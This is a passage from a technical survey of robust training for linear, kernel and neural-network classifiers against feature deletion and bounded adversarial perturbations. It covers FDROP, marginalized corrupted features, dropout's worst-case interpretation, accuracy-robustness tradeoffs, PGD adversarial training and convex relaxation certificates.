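Sometimes the budget can be set from knowledge of the threat. Maintenance records may show that no more than three sensors have ever failed together, or a manufacturer may state a tolerance for each reading. The budget should also be too small to allow a change that turns a 4 into a 9, since the classifier should not withstand such a change. Without knowledge of the threat, the budget can be chosen on a validation set if its inputs have the kind of damage that the classifier will meet, as mail from later months might. Choosing by error on clean data alone finds the budget that best prevents overfitting, which may be zero even when attackers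 are strong.

Clean validation data are enough if a program can compute or bound the worst case on them. Mesterharm and colleagues, who take a majority vote of classifiers that each use only some of the features, recommend choosing the number of features per classifier this way. Classifiers with more features are more accurate, but each corrupted feature then affects more of them, so an intermediate number is best.

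### Exact tests of linear classifiers

Finding the worst K deletions for a linear classifier takes one sort per example. The table shows the scores of the two classifiers from the four-feature example, w = (2, 1, 1, −0.5) and w′ = (1.25, 1.25, 1, 0), on the spam message (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Deletions K | Worst-case margin, w | Hinge loss, w | Worst-case margin, w′ | Hinge loss, w′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
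| 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Both classifiers are guaranteed to catch this message after any two deletions. With three, w misclassifies it and w′ scores exactly zero, which a cautious test counts as an error. The two therefore have the same error at every K, and only the margins show that w′ is safer. Kernel classifiers can seldom be tested this way, because a search for the worst input may miss it.

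The certificate covers only the examples tested. For new examples from the same source, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true worst-case error is likely to exceed the measured one. With 300 test examples, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the true error is more than 7 percentage points above the measured error. With 5,248 examples, that margin falls to 1.7 points. These figures assume that nobody used the test examples to choose the classifier.

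Mesterharm and colleagues apply the same inequality to their majority votes. A corrupted classifier can move one vote from the right label to a rival, which reduces the right label's lead by 2. If the adversary can corrupt c classifiers, an example is safe when its lead on clean data exceeds 2c. In one test, 25 classifiers voted on whether a printed character was italic. Their error was about 6 percent on clean data and at most 10 percent with five corrupted features. The team also plotted the error under a simple simulated attack. The worst-case error is at least that high, so it lies between that curve and the upper bound from the inequality.

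### Faults and how to recognize them

An excessive budget makes the weights collapse to zero. For norm-bounded changes, a short calculation gives the point at which this happens. Starting from zero weights, a small weight vector w changes the total hinge loss by

−w·Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ + mε‖w‖∗

for m examples divided equally between the classes. If this is never negative, no weights improve on zero. By the definition of the dual norm, that is the case once ε reaches half the distance between the class averages, measured in the norm that limits the attack. For an L-infinity attack on images whose average brightness differs between classes by at most 0.6 in any pixel, a budget of 0.3 therefore leaves nothing to learn. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a corresponding threshold for regression.

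If the classes are unequal in size, the bias remains after the collapse and the classifier gives every input the more common label. The error curve is then flat at the minority class's share of the data. Before this happens, the classifier still works on the common class but misclassifies most of the rare one, so it helps to plot each class's error separately.

Tuning on random damage and then reporting worst-case robustness is a mistake that is hard to notice, because the curve for random damage looks good. Suppose 10 of 100 features contribute 0.5 each to an example's margin and the rest contribute nothing. Deleting ten features at random removes one useful feature on average and lowers the margin from 5 to 4.5, while deleting the ten useful features lowers it to 0. Plotting the results of random and worst-case deletions against the number of deleted features shows the difference.

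A test can also go wrong by reusing attacks computed on an old classifier. The most damaging single deletion for w is the first feature. If retraining produces the weights (0.5, 2, 0.5, 0.5), deleting that feature leaves a margin of 3, but a fresh attack deletes the second feature and leaves 1.5. A sharp rise in error when the attack is recomputed is a sign of this fault. An attack that hardly affects even the ordinary classifier is also suspect. When Mesterharm and colleagues predicted which floor of a building a person was on from Wi-Fi signals, their simulated attack did little harm to any method. They were unsure whether the sparse data or their choice of attack explained this.

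Even with a sound budget and test, a classifier can fail because its features contain too little redundancy. Suppose the label is positive only when three particular features out of 1,000 are all present. Changing one of them changes the correct answer, and no other feature carries the same information. Mesterharm and colleagues calculate that each classifier in their vote would need more than 793 of the features to have an even chance of including all three. In practice, when redundancy is lacking, clean error rises as soon as training spreads the weights or divides the features, and worst-case error soon exceeds the error from always predicting the most common label. On a forest-cover dataset with 54 features, Mesterharm and colleagues' methods helped against one or two corrupted features, but with more corrupted features, every method did worse than that baseline.

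Finally, the test may use only the kinds of changes that the classifier trained against. Suppose the four-feature example had a fifth word, with a weight of −4, that was absent from the message. The word would not affect any deletion test, but a spammer who inserted it once would lower the margin of w from 3.5 to −0.5. Testing with a different kind of attack, such as insertion after training on deletion, would reveal the weakness, and real data from another period or source might too.

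### Training against average damage

If features disappear at random, training can minimize the average loss over possible deletions instead of the worst-case loss. *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2013) shows how to compute this average without generating damaged examples.

Suppose each feature disappears independently with probability q, and each surviving feature is divided by 1 − q, which keeps its average value unchanged. Call the damaged input x̃. The quadratic loss is (w·x̃ − y)², and the average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. The average score is w·x. Feature j has variance (q/(1 − q))xⱼ², and the variances add up because the deletions are independent. The average loss of one example is therefore

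(w·x − y)² + (q/(1 − q)) Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

and training on all possible deletions becomes

minimize over w: Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + (q/(1 − q)) Σⱼ wⱼ² Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²

This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each weight. The penalty is heavier for features with larger values, and solving one system of linear equations gives the optimum. (The 2013 paper does not rescale the surviving features, which without a bias changes only the length of the optimal weight vector. The longer version by van der Maaten and colleagues does rescale them, but its formula for the solution has q(1 − q) where its own table of variances implies q/(1 − q).)

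Average-case training also produces dense weights. For the single training example (2, 1, 1, 1) with label +1, it gives the weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) at q = 0.5, and FDROP with K = 1 gives (0.17, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The proportions are the same because both methods make every feature contribute equally to the margin. The methods differ when one feature is much more reliable than the rest. At q = 0.1 that feature is kept 90% of the time, so average-case training still relies on it, whereas the FDROP adversary can delete it every time.

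Other losses take more work. For the exponential loss, exp(−y·w·x̃), the average over all deletions is a product with one factor per feature, so a program doesn't have to list all 2ⁿ possible sets of deleted features. The logistic loss has no such formula, but van der Maaten and colleagues minimize an upper bound that uses the same product. Computing the bound's gradient takes about 10 times as long as computing the gradient of the ordinary logistic loss.

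### The comparison with FDROP

The team trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images and deleted up to 90 percent of the pixels at random from the test images. For each level of deletion, they tuned every method on validation images with the same share of pixels deleted. When half the pixels were missing, average-case training reduced the error by 40 percent for quadratic loss, 47 percent for exponential loss and 60 percent for logistic loss, compared with ordinary training on the same loss.

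The average-case logistic classifier outperformed FDROP at every level of deletion, but the quadratic and exponential versions did so only when many pixels were missing. Its loss function does not explain the logistic classifier's advantage, because with ordinary training FDROP's hinge loss did better than the logistic loss. FDROP improved only modestly on ordinary hinge-loss training.

van der Maaten and colleagues concluded that it is better to prepare for average than for worst-case damage when features go missing at test time. Their results support this for random deletion at a known rate. They did not test deletions chosen to do harm, so the experiment does not establish which method better resists an attacker.

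Average-case training also improved accuracy on intact text. On Amazon product reviews, it reduced the error by up to 22 percent and worked best with q around 0.8 or 0.9. Raising q above 0.9 corresponds to setting too large a budget in worst-case training, and the error rose sharply. Cross-validation often set the additional L2 penalty to zero, so random deletion already provided enough regularization.

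### Dropout and its worst-case interpretation

Dropout, a common training method for neural networks, deletes features or internal units at random. It usually draws new deletions at each training step instead of computing the exact average loss over possible deletions. For a linear model with deleted inputs, both approaches are meant to minimize the same average loss. On book reviews, van der Maaten and colleagues added up to 256 damaged copies of each training example. As the number of copies grew, the error fell towards that of training with the exact average.

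Dropout minimizes an average, but it also solves a worst-case problem with a weaker adversary. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* for generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. Their adversary multiplies each feature by a random factor between 0 and 1/(1 − δ). It can choose each factor's distribution, but each factor must have a mean of 1, and the factors must be independent of one another and of the example.

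The proof uses the fact that the loss is convex in each factor when the others are held fixed. Its value at any point between the factor's two limits is therefore no higher than the corresponding weighted average of its values at the limits. Moving all the probability to the limits, while keeping the average at 1, thus never lowers the expected loss. The factor is then 0 with probability δ and 1/(1 − δ) otherwise, which is dropout. The same argument applies to each feature in turn.

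The training loss under dropout is thus an upper bound on the expected loss for any such random rescaling of the training data. With δ = 0.5, a feature may vary between zero and twice its recorded value. But unlike the FDROP adversary, this adversary cannot look at a message and delete its most suspicious word, so the result gives no guarantee against a spammer who does.

Blanchet and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the deletion probability δ. Without dropout, the training loss of a fitted model falls below its expected loss about half the time in large samples. Setting δ = c/√n for n training examples, with a suitable c, makes the training loss overestimate the expected loss with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Quadrupling the data therefore halves δ. The rule is designed to guard against overfitting, so a user who expects sensors to fail still has to account for how often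 they do.

### When to use each approach

Average-case training is the better choice when failures are random, their rates are known, and the average error matters most. Sensors with different reliabilities can each have their own q. Average-case training also takes less computation and is less likely to lose accuracy by guarding against combinations of failures that almost never happen.

Worst-case training is better when someone chooses the changes after studying the classifier, or when each decision needs a guarantee. It may also suit failures that occur together, such as a power fault that disables a whole group of sensors, because independent deletion greatly underestimates how often they happen. With independent deletion at q = 0.05, the probability of losing five particular sensors at once is about 3 in 10 million.

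The training method does not restrict which tests a user can run. The exact worst case can be computed for any linear classifier, so a user who is unsure which method to choose can train with both and compare the results on the same validation attacks.

### The trade between clean and robust error

Robust training often raises clean error, and part of that increase can remain however much data is available. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies classes with normal distributions and equal spread. Under L2 attacks on two classes of equal size, the same classifier minimizes both clean and worst-case error. If one class is larger, minimizing each error requires a different boundary, so no classifier of any kind can minimize both.

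The effect is visible with a single feature. Let its average be 2 for spam and −2 for legitimate mail, with a standard deviation of 1, and let 20 percent of messages be spam. Suppose the feature can change by up to ε in both classes. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives a formula for the best robust classifier. Its weight here is 2 − ε, while its bias stays at half the logarithm of the ratio of spam to legitimate mail, or −0.69. The table compares how this classifier and the one with the lowest clean error perform under these changes.

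| Attack strength ε | Clean error, robust classifier | Worst-case error, robust classifier | Worst-case error, ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 12.3% |
| 1.5 | 5.4% | 18.6% | 24.7% |
| 1.9 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 38.2% |

At ε = 1, the robust classifier loses half a percentage point of accuracy on clean data and gains about one point under attack. At ε = 1.9, it labels almost every message legitimate, which makes it useless as a filter, even though no classifier can do better against an attack that strong.

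L-infinity attacks can force a trade-off between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack, even when the classes are equal in size. According to Dobriban and colleagues, the best linear classifier against these attacks shrinks the difference between the class averages in every feature and ignores features where the difference is small. Suppose one feature averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, 100 more average 0.3 and −0.3, and all have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary classifier uses all 101 features and has an error of about 0.02 percent on clean inputs, but an attack that can shift each feature by up to 0.5 raises its error to 80 percent. The robust classifier uses only the first feature and has an error of 2.3 percent on clean inputs and 6.7 percent under attack.

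When data is scarce, training for robustness can reduce accuracy on clean inputs, a tradeoff that more data would remove. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved that adding altered training examples to linear regression can raise clean error even when some linear predictor has no error on clean or altered inputs. For example, if the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (1, 0, 0), with output 1, the shortest weight vector that fits is (1, 0, 0). Adding an altered copy, (0, 1, 1), whose correct output is also 1, changes the shortest fit to (1, 0.5, 0.5), which puts weight on the irrelevant second feature. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the second and third have variances of 10 and 1, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 2.75.

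Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that robust self-training avoids this problem in noiseless linear regression. The method labels additional inputs with an ordinary model, then includes them in robust training.

Scarce data can also have the opposite effect. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) cites experiments in which adversarial training usually reduced clean accuracy but outperformed ordinary training when there were only a few examples. With only 50 training messages from Spambase, FDROP likewise made fewer errors on intact mail than a support vector machine.

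A model whose clean error is far above the lowest possible may also be able to become more robust without increasing that error. For linear regression with uncorrelated features of equal variance, *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) derives a clean-error threshold for each attack strength. If a user accepts a clean error above the threshold, robustness requires no further increase in that error. Below the threshold, a tradeoff between clean error and robustness may be unavoidable. For classification, *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) calculates the clean and robust accuracy of common training methods, but leaves open the best achievable tradeoff between the two for a given ratio of examples to features.

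## What carried over to adversarial training of neural networks, and what did not scale

A neural network computes its score in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as the ReLU, max(0, z). Training adjusts the weights of all the layers together, so a network learns its own features, whereas linear and kernel classifiers use features fixed in advance.

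Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make networks misclassify images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are fragile for the same arithmetic reason as linear classifiers. They used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to raise its current loss.

### The same training loop ten years apart

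Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal for networks as a minimax problem:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here θ is the network's weights, L is its loss and S is the uncertainty set. Apart from the missing regularizer, this is the problem researchers had been solving for support vector machines. For each batch of images, the training algorithm starts from a random point in S and searches for damaging changes by projected gradient descent (PGD). It then updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the altered images.

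The stochastic solver that Teo and colleagues described in 2007 has the same form. So does the modified Perceptron of Dekel and colleagues, which hides the most damaging features before each update.

| | Teo and colleagues, 2007 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Any set that a program can search | A norm ball, usually L-infinity |
| Search for the worst input | Exact for scaled word counts, by sorting | Approximate, by repeated gradient steps |
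| Update | Subgradient step for a linear or kernel classifier | Gradient step on all the weights of a network |
| Convergence guarantee | Average objective approaches the best possible | None that strictly applies |

Both algorithms treat the attack as fixed while they update the weights, even though a new classifier will face a new attack. For a convex loss, a short argument justifies this. Let g(w) be the worst-case loss of an example, ℓ(w, δ) its loss under one particular change, and δ\* the worst change at the current weights w. For any other weights w′,

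g(w′) ≥ ℓ(w′, δ\*) ≥ ℓ(w, δ\*) + ∇ℓ(w, δ\*)·(w′ − w) = g(w) + ∇ℓ(w, δ\*)·(w′ − w)

The first inequality holds because δ\* is one of the permitted changes, and the second because ℓ is convex in the weights. The slope at the worst input is therefore a subgradient of the worst-case loss. If the search finds a change whose loss is 0.1 below the worst, the bound becomes 0.1 weaker, so a slightly inexact search does limited harm.

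The second inequality fails for networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. Mądry and colleagues instead used Danskin's theorem to argue that the gradient at the worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a continuously differentiable loss and the exact worst input. They acknowledged that ReLU units violate the first condition and that PGD only approximates the worst input. Their evidence that the method works anyway is that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in their experiments.

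### Influence and independent rediscovery

Similar algorithms can have different sources. Goodfellow and colleagues cite no work on robust optimization or robust support vector machines. Mądry and colleagues trace their formulation to Abraham Wald, who developed minimax statistics from 1939 onwards, and refer readers to *Robust Optimization*, a 2009 textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. They do not cite Globerson and Roweis, Teo and colleagues, Dekel and colleagues or Xu and colleagues, and they cite Torkamani's thesis only among other recent work on adversarial examples.

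The general framework therefore came from robust optimization and was credited to it, while the training loop looks like an independent rediscovery. Missing citations don't prove independence, since ideas can also spread through intermediate papers. Mądry and colleagues name two such papers from 2015, by Huang and colleagues and by Shaham and colleagues, that had already considered a version of the minimax problem for networks.

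*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) cites Xu and colleagues' 2009 paper as an example of robust optimization for linear models. It presents its own method as the next step after the work of Goodfellow and Mądry.

### Logistic regression with the penalty inside the loss

Logistic regression is the simplest case in which adversarial training for networks and robust training for linear classifiers coincide. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked models with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

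δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ loss)

For logistic regression, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −y·w times a positive number, so δ = −εy × sign(w). This is the worst L-infinity change for a linear classifier, and it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The worst-case logistic loss is therefore

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

(The formula in the paper also multiplies the norm by y, which would make large weights lower the loss of negative examples. The derivation gives the version above.)

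The damage can be severe because many small changes add up. A logistic regression model's error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent when the attack changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range.

Ordinary L1 weight decay also adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. The table compares it with adversarial training for w = (2, 1, 1, −0.5) and ε = 0.4, which give ε‖w‖₁ = 1.8.

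| Clean margin | Clean loss | Worst-case loss | Added by the attack | Added by weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 2.396 | 1.42 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.854 | 0.65 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.168 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.8 |

Training depends on the slope of the loss, which fades in the same way. At a fixed clean margin, a small increase in ‖w‖₁ raises the worst-case loss by εp times the increase, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label after the attack. At a clean margin of 3.5, p is 0.15, and at 8 it is 0.002, so the loss then puts almost no pressure on the weights to shrink further. Weight decay does not weaken as margins grow. The hinge loss with separate budgets behaves similarly to the worst-case loss, except that its penalty reaches exactly zero.

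Larger weights make the penalty fade only for examples further than ε from the boundary. Doubling all the weights, with no bias, doubles both the clean margin and ε‖w‖₁. An example whose clean margin was 3.5 then has a worst-case margin of 7 − 3.6 = 3.4, and its loss falls from 0.168 to 0.033. If the clean margin was 1.5, the worst-case margin becomes 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and the loss rises from 0.85 to 1.04. If a model cannot move most examples further than ε from the boundary, adversarial training makes its underfitting worse, as Goodfellow and colleagues warned.

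*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes geometrically how the two methods differ for linear models. Adversarial training shifts the data relative to the loss, while weight decay rescales the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training of a network on MNIST with ε = 0.25. L1 weight decay on the first layer left the training error above 5 percent even with a coefficient a hundred times smaller, and still smaller coefficients gave no benefit. They noted that weight decay overestimates the possible damage even more with several classes, because it treats each class's score as if the adversary could attack it separately.

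### What training lost when it moved to networks

For a linear classifier, one gradient-sign step finds the worst change within an L-infinity bound. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, point out that multi-step PGD training therefore reduces to the one-step method on linear models. In a network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one step may land far from the worst input.

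In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, training against the one-step attack reduced a network's error on MNIST digits altered by that attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, while training with random changes of the same size left the error at 86.2 percent. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at large ε learned to recognize the narrow range of images that the one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

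PGD is a stronger search, but it can also stop at a local maximum. To see how much this matters, the team ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different inputs with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks will seldom do much better. The team acknowledged that a rare input with a far higher loss could still exist.

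Neural networks lack both the exact search and the exact robustness test that linear classifiers allow. A network's accuracy against one attack is only an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. The team's MNIST network was right 93.2 percent of the time against one run of 40 PGD steps, but only 89.3 percent against 20 runs of 100 steps with the same permitted changes.

Convexity in the weights is lost too. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units,

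f(x) = v₁ max(0, u₁x) + v₂ max(0, u₂x)

With (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) = (1, 1, −1, −1), the score equals x. Swapping the two units gives (−1, −1, 1, 1) and the same score. For ε = 0.5, both settings have zero worst-case hinge loss on a positive example at 2 and a negative example at −2. Halfway between the settings, every weight is zero and each example has a loss of 1. The worst-case loss is therefore not convex in the weights, because a convex function cannot rise between two points where it is zero.

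Without convexity, a solver cannot prove that its solution is the best, and a failed run is harder to interpret. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although they could learn from unaltered images. They also found that wider networks avoided this collapse, and that the worst-case training loss fell as width increased. For a linear classifier, a short calculation can predict the budget at which the same collapse occurs.

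Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a linear score cannot be flat near each training point and still give different points different labels. A sufficiently large network can represent a function that does both, but training is not guaranteed to find the right weights.

### Convex relaxations for networks

Wong and Kolter recovered a guarantee by using the duality step that had removed the inner maximization for support vector machines. The ReLU is the only obstacle to treating the search for the worst input as a linear program. If a unit's input ẑ is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u, they replace the equation z = max(0, ẑ) with three linear constraints:

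z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)

These describe a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. When every such unit is relaxed this way, a linear program gives the lowest possible lead of the true label over a rival. Because the relaxed adversary can do everything the real one can and more, a positive lead proves the example is safe.

A separate linear program for every example and rival label would take too long to solve. However, any permitted solution of the dual program gives a valid lower bound, even if it is not the best one. Wong and Kolter choose one that requires a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. The result has the form

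lowest lead ≥ q·x + a − ε‖q‖₁

where the pass computes q and a. The vector q takes the place of a linear classifier's weights, and the L1 norm is again the dual norm for L-infinity changes. For other norm budgets, the corresponding dual norm replaces it. If no unit's input can change sign, the network is linear over the permitted set and the bound is exact.

In FDROP, the relaxation allowed partial deletions, which never helped the adversary, so the robust counterpart was exact. The network relaxation does help the adversary. Take the score

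f(x) = 1 + 2 max(0, x) − 1.5 max(0, x + 0.5)

for a positive example at x = 0 with ε = 1.

| Method | Lowest score |
|---|---|
| Exact search | 0.25 |
| Linear program with relaxed ReLUs | −0.125 |
| Single backward pass | −0.25 |

The example is safe, but neither bound can prove it. The linear program lets the two hidden units take combinations of values that no input produces, and the backward pass adds another gap because its dual solution is not optimal. In deeper networks, the limits l and u for later layers also come from such bounds, so the gaps can build up.

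Training to minimize the bound can reduce the gaps. The table gives Wong and Kolter's error rates for convolutional networks on three image datasets and a one-hidden-layer network on smartphone sensor data.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
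| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| Human activity, 0.05 | Robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | Robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The true worst-case error on these test sets lies between the last two columns. (For house numbers, the paper's text gives slightly higher figures than its table.) For the robustly trained networks, the gap is between 0.4 and 7 points, small enough to make the bound useful. For ordinary networks, the bound is usually uninformative. Training for the guarantee also reduces accuracy, and on Fashion-MNIST the clean error more than doubled.

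The size of the input and the network was a harder limit. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Computing the bounds is equivalent to processing one extra example for every input dimension, plus one for every hidden unit whose input can change sign. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Wong and Kolter called the method in this form infeasible for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its running time does not grow exponentially, however, unlike that of exact verification methods, which may have to consider every combination of active and inactive units.

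### Three limits of scale

Robust linear and kernel training ran into three limits that had different causes, and researchers have removed some of them more completely than others.

The early optimization programs for deleted features, such as FDROP's, needed one variable for each feature of each example, which limited how well they scaled. Solvers that find the worst deletions by sorting don't need these variables, so this limit has largely disappeared for linear classifiers.

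Norm budgets had a related problem, because their closed forms need few variables but general-purpose solvers were slow. Two years after *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* pointed out the lack of specialized algorithms, Ribeiro and colleagues supplied some. For logistic regression, the difficulty is that norms have sharp corners, which slow gradient descent down. They moved the norm into a constraint by adding a single variable t:

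minimize over w, t: Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(t − yᵢw·xᵢ)) subject to t ≥ ε‖w‖∗

The loss rises with t, so t equals ε‖w‖∗ at the optimum and the problem is the same as before, but the objective is now smooth. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves (w, t) to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, which takes one sort for L-infinity attacks and less work for L2 attacks.

The guaranteed error of one-step adversarial training after k steps is proportional to 1/√k. The new method improves this to 1/k, or to 1/k² with momentum, which reuses information from the previous step. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an error of 0.0001 takes 100 million steps at the first rate, 10,000 at the second and 100 at the third. These are worst-case rates, but the new methods also converged faster on MNIST.

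For regression, the team used repeated ridge regressions with changing weights, an approach they later extended to kernels. On the whole genomes of 504 lines of wheat, their solver finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a general-purpose package, had not converged after a day. On each of seven other datasets, L-infinity training with its default budget did better than a lasso tuned by cross-validation when an attacker changed each test feature by up to 0.2. For example, R² on Abalone was 0.18 with robust training and −0.37 with the lasso. The solvers cover L2 and L-infinity budgets but not deletions, and the classification method handles only two classes directly.

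The size of the kernel matrix imposes a different limit. Doubling the sample size quadruples the memory the matrix needs and multiplies the time for an exact kernel ridge regression by about eight. In their kernel paper, Ribeiro and colleagues mention two standard remedies, approximate linear solvers and low-rank approximations of the matrix, but do not test them.

Random features avoid the kernel matrix, so prediction time doesn't depend on the number of training examples. The approximation can reduce robustness, though. Yadav and colleagues found that classifiers with random features generally became more robust as the number of features grew, except for the approximate Laplacian kernel trained with squared loss. Random features have therefore eased the scaling limit, but how much robustness is lost depends on how many features a user has the computing power to use.

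The third limit is that the features are fixed, which a faster solver can't change. A Gaussian kernel compares photographs pixel by pixel, so it may assign a low similarity to two pictures of the same cat in different positions. Learning the features would help, but the proof that the training problem is convex would no longer apply.

Recursive feature machines, which adjust their kernel between fits, partly avoid this problem. Each fit can still be a convex problem, though the whole sequence may not be. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, these machines kept nearly all the robustness of their starting kernels, although further rounds of feature learning could reduce it.

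An adversary who changes a model's internal features is also weaker when the model learns those features. Goodfellow and colleagues applied fixed-size changes to a network's hidden units instead of its input, and networks with unbounded units learned larger activations, which made the changes relatively small. A fixed Gaussian kernel prevents this because it maps every input to a vector of length 1. The feature-space adversary of robust kernel training therefore has no direct equivalent in networks with unbounded units.

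| Limit | Source | Progress | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable per example and feature | Writing the adversary's deletions into the program | Sorting inside a gradient or bundle method | Little for linear classifiers |
| Kernel matrix | A value for every pair of examples | Random features | Less robustness with too few features |
| Fixed features | Scores must be linear in the weights | Recursive feature machines | No convex method that learns features and classifier together |

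### Robust image classification in 2026

Robust training remains the main defence for image classifiers. According to Yadav and colleagues, few defences have proved effective apart from adversarial training and its certified variants, such as Wong and Kolter's. Robust training still takes much more computation than ordinary training and can reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

Much of the computation in adversarial training goes to the inner search. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10 photographs, so each weight update took about eight gradient computations instead of one. In Yadav and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training took far longer for kernel classifiers than for neural networks.
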